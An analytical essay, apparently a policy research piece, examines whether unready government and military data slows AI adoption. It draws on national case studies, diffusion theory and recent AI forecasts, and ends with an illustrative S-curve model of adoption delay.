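Cases in which only one thing changed are better evidence than rankings, though they are few and not a representative sample. Access to data was clearly the limiting factor at the Treasury, which already had the payment systems, the staff and a precise question to answer. It stopped or recovered millions of dollars in payments within months of getting the full list of deaths. The check needed no sophisticated AI, but a model that flags suspect payments would depend on the same kind of access.

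In other cases, getting the data changed little. The Pentagon's senior leaders seem to have made little routine use of the non-financial data in its central repository, and the Army didn't regularly act on forecasts for its helicopters even after installing the technology. The services also lacked crews and spare parts, which better records would not have supplied.

The Maven platform already had its data connections when new models replaced Claude, and the replacement took months. That suggests connecting data takes up much of the time needed to build an integrated system. However, the first version of Maven also had to wait for an approved host, software, contracts and users, all of which were already in place for the replacement models.

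These cases fit the worked example fairly well. Data sets the pace where an office has everything else in place, and many offices don't.

### Countries with well-joined records

If data were the main obstacle everywhere, countries that joined up their records long ago should now run more integrated AI than others. Estonia is the obvious test case. Its public databases have exchanged information through a common system called X-Road since 2001. Since 2020, its unemployment insurance fund has used a machine-learning tool called OTT to estimate how likely a jobseeker is to find work, so that advisers can focus on those at risk of long unemployment. OTT is fully integrated, since it draws on records and shapes a routine process.

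Denmark has linked its registers through a personal identity number since 1968. Its benefits agency uses up to 60 algorithms to look for possible fraud, according to Amnesty International's *Coded Injustice* (2024), which criticised them as mass surveillance. In Singapore, a 2018 law lets ministers direct agencies to share data and makes it a crime for officials to misuse the data. Yet the best-known AI tool for Singapore's officials is a chatbot called Pair, and similar assistants also spread quickly in countries with much messier records.

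Joined records seem to make some integrated systems easier to build, but nobody seems to have counted such systems across countries using a common definition. The OECD tabulates AI use by function of government rather than counting integrated systems, and Singapore isn't a member. Countries' own inventories don't help much either, because they mix plans with working systems.

OECD findings suggest that linked records aren't enough to ensure AI adoption. Most member countries have data-sharing systems, but AI use remains limited in some policy areas. The OECD's *Strengthening digital public infrastructure and data governance* says the availability of such systems "has not automatically translated into impact". The quotation refers to digital services in general, and a country can have a data-exchange system that half its agencies don't use.

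Australia came second to South Korea in the OECD's latest digital-government index (Global Government Forum, *Korea, Australia and Portugal ranked top for digital government*). In late 2025, 87% of the 175 Australian agencies that answered a National Archives survey used AI. Only 15% used it to manage their information, and 8% to create metadata, the descriptions that let people find and understand records (IDM, *Agencies Slow To Apply AI To Records Work*). AI could do some of the work of preparing data, but most of these agencies hadn't yet used it for that.

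Nordic reports give reasons other than data for slow progress. Implement Consulting Group's *AI i den offentlige sektor* (2026) argues that many Danish public bodies are still far from the effect politicians hoped for, and blames the lack of a coordinated approach to putting AI into operation. For Norway, Rambøll calls for clearer national coordination and better guidance for organisations that want to use AI but don't know how. Both firms are consultancies, and coordination and guidance are close to what they sell. Still, Denmark and Norway have some of the best public registers in the world, and their quality doesn't seem to be the main complaint.

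Denmark also had a case in which the records were good enough but the public objected. Gladsaxe, a municipality near Copenhagen, wanted to combine data on parents' jobs, health and missed appointments to find children at risk. The scheme drew heavy criticism in 2018 and never went into regular use. Its data was probably more ready than most governments', but the scheme lacked legal permission and public consent.

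Several things confound these comparisons. Estonia, Denmark and Singapore are small, so fewer agencies have to agree. They also have capable digital agencies, which could have produced both the joined records and the AI. Trust differs too. In *Redegørelse om Danmarks Digitale Udvikling 2026* (2026), Denmark's digital ministry calls broad trust one of the country's most important conditions for success, while the OECD found that only 52% of people across 30 countries trusted their government to use their personal data for legitimate purposes. Because of these differences, a country that copies X-Road can't expect the same results as Estonia.

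### China's two speeds

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 language model in January 2025 with open weights, so anyone could download and run it. Within weeks, city and provincial governments across China announced that they had installed it. In February, the Futian district of Shenzhen presented 70 "AI digital employees" built on DeepSeek to do work such as checking the format of official documents and routing citizens' requests.

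China's own defence experts sounded much less confident. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reviewed dozens of their Chinese-language journal articles. The experts described trouble collecting, managing and analysing military data, along with weaknesses in sensors, networks, testing and security. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so it has far less combat data to learn from than Ukraine.

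AI probably spread faster in some government uses partly because data mattered less there. Local governments used DeepSeek largely for documents that officials already had in front of them. But open weights also removed two other obstacles, because local governments needed no licence for the model and could run it on their own servers without sending records to a company. National leaders had also clearly shown their enthusiasm for AI, which gave local officials a strong incentive to announce an installation early, whether or not many people were using it.

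The military evidence also has problems. The articles Bresnick reviewed predate DeepSeek's R1, and a researcher who wants money for data projects has a motive to stress how bad the data is. China's military has not avoided language models either, since Reuters reported in October 2025 that a dozen procurement notices from military bodies that year mentioned DeepSeek. Mistakes by a district office's chatbot do little harm, while mistakes by a missile unit's targeting software can kill people, so armies would probably adopt the targeting software more slowly even if their data were excellent.

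## What data readiness implies for forecasts of AI diffusion

Locked, secret, unlabelled and outdated records suggest that governments and armed forces will take up AI slowly, even if the technology keeps improving fast. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. Much of the state's data is not ready for AI.
2. The state's most valuable uses of AI need that data.
3. The data improves slowly, and AI does little to speed up the work.
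4. There is no cheap way round unready data.
5. Therefore the state's adoption of AI will lag by years.

The claim that the state lags in adopting AI needs a comparison. Companies also have old software and departments that won't share data, so most of these obstacles don't put the state behind the private sector, although classification might. The argument works better as a claim about the gap between what AI can do and what the state does with it.

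### Why useful technologies spread slowly

*The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economic historian Paul David, uses the history of electric motors to explain why computers had done so little for productivity. Factories could buy motors in the 1880s, but the large productivity gains in American manufacturing came only in the 1920s.

A steam-powered factory ran its machines from one engine, which turned a long shaft near the ceiling. Belts carried power from the shaft to each machine, so owners put machines where the shaft could reach them, regardless of the order the work needed. Many of the first owners to electrify replaced the steam engine with one large motor but kept the shafts and belts, and they gained little, according to an O'Reilly interview on AI adoption. The big gains came after owners gave each machine its own motor and rebuilt the factory around the flow of work.

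David thought much of the delay in electrifying factories was rational, since owners would have lost money by scrapping buildings that still worked. An agency whose 40-year-old system pays benefits correctly every month is in a similar position. But electric motors did little to make new factories cheaper, whereas AI can write much of the software that replaces old software. Electrification is also only one case, and people cite it because it was slow.

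Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, developed *adoption-capacity theory* to explain why some armed forces adopt an innovation and others don't. According to the theory, adoption depends on how much money the innovation costs and how much an organisation has to change to use it. Aircraft carriers require a lot of money and organisational change, and few navies have ever run them well. Nuclear weapons are also expensive, but a country can add them with less change to the rest of its forces.

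In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026) draws on experience as an Army aviation officer to show how a well-funded drone project can fail when the organisation doesn't change. In 2006 a task force in Iraq paired Apache helicopters with drones. One commander put its mission success rate at up to 95%, compared with 80% when the two operated separately. From 2014 the Army tried a similar pairing with the Shadow, an older drone, as a stopgap after it gave up its scout helicopters. The Shadow was slow to launch and couldn't fly in some weather that the Apache could handle, and the pilots were too busy to work with it. Units began leaving their Shadows behind when they deployed, but the Army continued the project until 2025, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars.

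Making data ready takes both money and organisational change, the two ingredients Horowitz identifies. Money buys labels and export software fairly quickly, but getting an officer to share records that could embarrass the unit, or a mechanic to remove a part that still works, takes organisational change.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, applied a similar idea to whole countries in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argued that a country gains lasting power from a general-purpose technology more by spreading it through its economy than by inventing it first. On this view, a broad supply of ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology matters more than a few brilliant laboratories. The theory doesn't transfer neatly to government departments, because a tax office that adopts technology slowly can't lose its customers as a company can,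 and an army may not find out that it has fallen behind until a war.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, applied this reasoning to AI in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. The essay draws on Ding's book, according to *Existential and/or Normal Technology*. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to have profound effects, but "on the timescale of decades", as quoted in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*. They separate four stages: researchers develop a capability, companies turn it into products, early users find out what the products are good for, and finally organisations and laws adapt. The last stage usually takes longest.

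Narayanan and Kapoor's slogan is "deployment is not diffusion", a distinction much like the one between having access to a tool and using it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk for the World Bank that shares its title with the essay, Narayanan gave the example of generative AI. In 2024, 40% of US adults used it, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that better models won't remove the barriers to diffusion. Air traffic control, for instance, still depends on mid-20th-century technology even though everyone can see the harm done by the delay.

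The best-known opposing view comes from the AI Futures Project, a research group. Its *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) described a future in which AI automates AI research and soon outperforms people at almost everything. The group's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replied directly to Narayanan and Kapoor. It argued that much of the evidence for slow diffusion came from tools such as sepsis-prediction programs, which a hospital has to buy, connect to its systems and train its staff to use. Meanwhile, doctors started typing cases into ChatGPT without asking anyone, and in one study 76% of them used it for clinical decisions. The group thinks the most aggressive adopters set the speed of diffusion, not the most cautious, and it counted government and the military among the three adopters that matter most.

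Narayanan and Kapoor replied that such figures often include mundane uses. In an American Medical Association survey, most doctors used AI, but only 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

The two camps are partly describing different kinds of AI, since the sepsis program is an integrated system and ChatGPT is an assistant. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot platform, spread much as ChatGPT did among doctors. The critics are right that staff can adopt AI before their institution is ready, but the spread of GenAI.mil doesn't show that integrated systems will spread as fast.

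Another critique, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects to the inference itself, since effects that arrive gradually at first may still speed up later. Members of both camps accepted something close to this in November 2025 in a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI would spread gradually until someone builds "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best people can. They also agreed that if anyone builds and deploys it within a decade, the "normal technology" view will have failed. They therefore disagree mostly about how capable AI will become, and only partly about how institutions behave. The statement underestimated how quickly AI would improve. Both camps expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but within a year of the statement AI was solving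 famous open problems in mathematics.

### How unready the data is, and which uses need it

Officials have often said that government data is not ready for AI. Steckler reports that in 2024 the manager of Project Linchpin, an Army programme for supplying AI, said the data was "spread out all over the place" and unlabelled. A Navy official said the service captured only a tiny percentage of the data its warships produce.

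But the same records can be ready for one use and not for another, as the Army's logistics data showed, so the claim that "much of the state's data is not ready" is too vague to test. A testable version would give the share of planned AI projects whose records aren't good enough for them, and nobody seems to have measured that.

For some military uses, the data doesn't exist, so data-sharing orders and new software can't solve the problem. Steckler compares autonomous drones with Waymo's driverless cars. Waymo's latest data set covers more than 500,000 hours of driving in the places where its cars will operate. No army has a comparable record of its next battlefield, and an enemy will use decoys and smoke to spoil whatever data the army collects.

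Whether the most valuable uses need the state's data depends on what counts as valuable. The Maven targeting platform suggests that they do. According to an intelligence official whom Steckler cites, computer vision raised the number of targets that staff could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and adding the language model Claude raised it to 5,000. Claude was useful there because Maven already had its data connections. But targets per day are a poor measure of value, since, as Steckler points out, the faster pace brought no strategic success in Iran.

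Members of the AI Futures Project gave a counterexample that requires no records. In 2025, observers noticed that new US tariff rates resembled what several chatbots suggested, though the government denied using AI to set them. If the observers were right, a single chatbot session shaped national policy. But this would show only that AI can influence policy without data, not that it is useful without data. A minister who asks a chatbot which hospitals to expand will get a much better answer if the chatbot has data on waiting times.

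Rewriting old government software is a better counterexample, because an AI agent needs the source code, which the department usually has, but no cleaned or labelled records. This is probably among the most valuable uses of AI in government, because old programs hold up other projects. The premise that AI needs prepared data seems right for uses such as paying benefits, repairing vehicles and finding targets, but wrong for programming and much office work. Nobody seems to have ranked the state's uses of AI by value, so it is unclear which group matters more.

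### Whether AI can speed up the work or avoid it

Governments were slow to modernise their data and systems before 2025. US agencies replaced 28 of their 65 most urgent old systems in about six years, and the Pentagon has been ordering its offices to share data since 2003. But most of that work took place before capable AI agents existed. The Army Data Operations Center, which uses agents to help a small staff, reports solving some data problems in days instead of months, and British officials say that AI tools did nine months of software repair in four weeks. Both figures come from the organisations that did the work, but they suggest that AI can speed it up.

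Narayanan and Kapoor would expect these gains to be limited. They argue that AI tends to speed up the parts of a job that weren't slowing it down, while the bottlenecks remain because of regulation or other outside constraints. In data work, someone still has to decide who may see a record, whether to lower its classification, and which of two conflicting tax balances is correct. Even if AI prepared those decisions within minutes, approval could still take weeks.

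How long approval takes depends on how much leaders want the result. Steckler reports that before 2022 Ukraine took one to two years on average to test and approve an unmanned system, and that during the war it cut this to as little as two weeks. Steckler expects that a total war with a comparable power would lower most barriers to military AI, but not all. Even during the war, the first F-16 fighters reached Ukraine only in August 2024, after the United States agreed in May 2023 to send them, and Ukraine needed several more months to fly them consistently. Slow improvement in data therefore reflects peacetime priorities as much as the data itself, and each improvement in AI speeds up the technical part of the work.

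Governments can already work around unready data by letting users upload files to a chatbot, copying old databases, or using pre-trained models, which need fewer labels. The most serious challenge to the argument that unready data slows adoption is an agent that operates an old system through its screens, as a clerk would. Copying a million case histories this way would take one agent nearly four months, but 100 copies working in parallel would need about 28 hours. The department would not have to build an API or replace the old system. If the agent used a clerk's account for work the clerk is already allowed to do, it might not need a data-sharing agreement either.

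The old system would have to handle 100 sessions at once, and security staff would reasonably worry, because a million rapid look-ups would also look like data theft. Reliability was another concern. According to the joint statement of November 2025, neither camp would have been surprised if AI still failed to book a flight on an ordinary website in 2029. Models have improved a great deal since, and screen reading is easy to check, for example by having two agents read the same screen and comparing the results.

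An agent of this kind could easily work around many old systems and some silos. It could not make a forbidden use of data lawful, move secrets to an unclassified network, or notice an error that every record shares. So the premise that there is no easy workaround is much stronger for legal limits, classification and wrong records than for old software.

Even if all the premises were true, data work would delay adoption by years only if nothing else took nearly as long. In the benefits-office example, 18 months of data work delayed the project by only three months, because security approval took 15. Steckler sorts the barriers to military AI into eight groups, including culture, procurement, manufacturing and testing, and treats data as one of several technical problems. In 2024, a US warship's captain put off installing an AI-based software update because of doubts about using it in combat.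 Better data alone would probably not have changed the captain's mind, since the crew also lacked the training and doctrine to trust the system. The state may well adopt AI years late for reasons like this one, which would make the conclusion true even though the argument for it is wrong.

### What recent forecasts assume about government

In the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. They mean the point at which a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

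Their main evidence was an estimate by METR, a research group that measures AI abilities, that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the speed-up due to AI. They also used staff reports of faster work and Anthropic's figures on how much of its research it had automated. Their previous forecast, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), relied on how much AI speeds up programmers and on AI companies' revenue.

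The forecast is about what AI will be able to do, so these inputs don't need to cover how governments use it, and none of them does. AI that can automate all white-collar work would not necessarily do the work of a ministry that hasn't given it access to its files. The only assumption that involves governments is that nobody deliberately slows AI development much.

Such AI could still write the export software, label the images and work out what an old status code meant. If the forecast is right, the technical part of preparing data could become very fast within a few years, leaving mainly the decisions that people keep for themselves. The AI Futures Project's members expect advanced AI to help with those too, by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape, but persuading an office to drop a safeguard doesn't remove the danger it was meant to prevent.

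In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, the Pentagon scales up its contracts with the leading AI company in late 2026, but bureaucracy and procurement slow integration. The Pentagon actually signed deals worth up to $800 million with four AI companies earlier, in mid-2025. The slow integration looks about right so far. In the scenario, the cause is procurement rather than data, and the evidence for late 2026 isn't enough to separate the effects of the two.

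Forecasts from expert panels are less informative about AI adoption in government. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel repeatedly surveys AI experts, members of the public and *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record of predicting events. According to Aigazine, a secondary source, the experts expect AI to assist with 18% of US working hours by 2030, up from 4.1%. That figure includes public employees but isn't broken down by sector. Federal, state and local governments employ roughly one in seven American workers. If AI assisted with 18% of private-sector working hours and no government ones, the national figure would still be about 15%, so the forecast is compatible with almost any pace of adoption in government.

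*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, describes the panel's June 2026 round, which covered AI's effect on society by 2040, the arrival of human-level AI and what might help or block that arrival. Obstacles to building such AI differ from obstacles to using it in a tax office. In a separate survey, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) and its partners asked 69 leading economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public about AI's effects on the economy as a whole, but they don't seem to have asked separately about government.

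| Forecast | What it predicts | What it assumes about government adoption |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* (April 2025) | Superhuman AI during 2027 | Pentagon contracts grow in late 2026, but bureaucracy and procurement slow integration |
| Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) | Transformative effects over decades | Institutions reform slowly, even if AI improves fast |
| Expert panel | AI assists with 18% of US working hours by 2030 | Nothing separate; public employees are part of the total |
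| Steckler (August 2026) | Slow spread of military AI in peacetime | A total war would lower most barriers, but some would remain |
| Lifland and colleagues (November 2026) | Superhuman AI researcher, probably in 2027 | Nothing, except that nobody deliberately slows AI much |

### Forecasters have mostly expected too little

Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress, which is a reason to be wary of concluding from the state's bad data that little will change soon. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they expected in six months took six to 18.

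Some forecasts greatly underestimated AI progress. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, some of the hardest in mathematics, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them in September 2026. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026. It scored 94% by September.

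The AI Futures Project's forecasts have been both too fast and too slow. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. Then in November they were surprised by the speed-up they inferred from METR's estimate. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given a speed-up that large less than a 4% chance.

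Forecasts about the use of AI were more accurate than forecasts about its abilities. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. Those who expected little effect on national output or employment by now were right. This is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor would predict, with abilities improving quickly and consequences following slowly. But use was still more than 40% above the forecast. Todd also chose which forecasts to score and included several of Todd's own, so the sample is not neutral.

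For the state, the lesson applies mostly to the steps that depend on what AI can do. A forecast that agents will still be unable to operate a 1980s benefits system in 2029 is the same kind of forecast as those that failed. Todd's scores give no reason to doubt a forecast that Congress won't have rewritten the Privacy Act by then, because that forecast isn't about what AI can do.

### A model with two kinds of use

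The evidence so far suggests dividing the state's possible uses of AI in two. A share *s* of them, such as drafting and programming, needs no prepared data. The rest arrive *L* years later because they have to wait for data. If *F*(*t*) is the share of uses that the state would have adopted *t* years after suitable AI became available, with no wait for data, then total adoption is

*A*(*t*) = *s* · *F*(*t*) + (1 − *s*) · *F*(*t* − *L*)

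Technologies usually spread along an S-curve, slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again as the remaining users run out. A simple one is

*F*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2(*t* − 1.5)))

which passes 50% after a year and a half. Suppose that *s* is 0.4, so that 40% of uses need no prepared data. These numbers, like the curve, are illustrative and don't come from measurements.

After two years, adoption among the uses that need no prepared data is *F*(2), or 73%. If *L* is four years, adoption among the other uses is *F*(−2), or about 0.1%, and total adoption is 0.4 × 73% + 0.6 × 0.1%, or 29%. If *L* is one year, adoption among the other uses is *F*(1), or 27%, and total adoption is 45%.

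| Years after suitable AI arrives | Uses needing no prepared data | All uses, *L* = 1 | All uses, *L* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 14% | 11% |
| 2 | 73% | 45% | 29% |
| 3 | 95% | 82% | 39% |
| 4 | 99% | 97% | 43% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 84% |

Total adoption in the first year is almost the same with a one-year delay (14%) as with a four-year delay (11%), so early adoption counts can't show how much the data matters. With the four-year delay, adoption nearly stops growing between the third and fourth years. A forecaster could easily mistake this plateau for the ceiling, but adoption roughly doubles over the next two years as the delayed uses arrive.

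The curve also shows how forecasters can underestimate future adoption. Among uses with no delay, adoption rises from under 1% a year before the starting point to about 5% at the starting point. A forecaster who extended that rise in a straight line would predict 13% two years later, but the curve gives 73%. If the state's integrated systems are at that early point, their small number is weak evidence that they will spread slowly.

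Raising *s* brings earlier gains, while shortening *L* helps more later. Suppose better agents let more uses avoid data preparation, raising *s* from 0.4 to 0.6 while *L* stays at four years. Adoption after two years is then 44%, almost the same as if *L* had instead fallen to one year. After four years, adoption is 61% with the higher *s* and 97% with the shorter delay. The higher *s* leads to less adoption by then because the uses that still need data preparation have to wait just as long as before.

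The model leaves out a lot. It treats a chatbot that tidies emails the same as a system that finds fraud, but in a real state the delays would differ between uses, and some uses would never arrive. It also keeps *L* fixed, whereas a project that starts in 2028 will have better AI to prepare its data than one that started in 2024. A war could shorten *L* suddenly. If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, the technical part of *L* could shrink while the legal part hardly changes, so it would make sense to estimate them separately.

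The government could estimate *s* from existing inventories of AI uses. Two reviewers could read a random sample of 300 entries and mark which ones depend on the agency's own data, which would give the share to within about six percentage points. They would also need to look beyond the inventories, because officials tend to list only uses that seemed feasible. About a quarter of the uses that GAO counted at US agencies in 2024 were generative, but this isn't an estimate of *s*, because some generative systems search an agency's records and some older kinds of AI, such as translation software, don't need them.

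*L* is harder to estimate. As in the benefits-office example, it is the delay that data work adds to the project, not the time the work itself takes. To estimate it, analysts need the start and end dates of data access, approval, contracting and training for each project, and must then calculate when the project would have finished if the data had been ready on the first day. Some of the dates could come from the Army Data Operations Center's tickets, the War Data Platform's connection records and the delays that the Marine Corps has told its data stewards to track. Analysts would also have to include abandoned projects, counting each as a delay at least as long as the time it ran. Using only finished projects would underestimate *L*, because the projects with the worst data are the least likely to finish.
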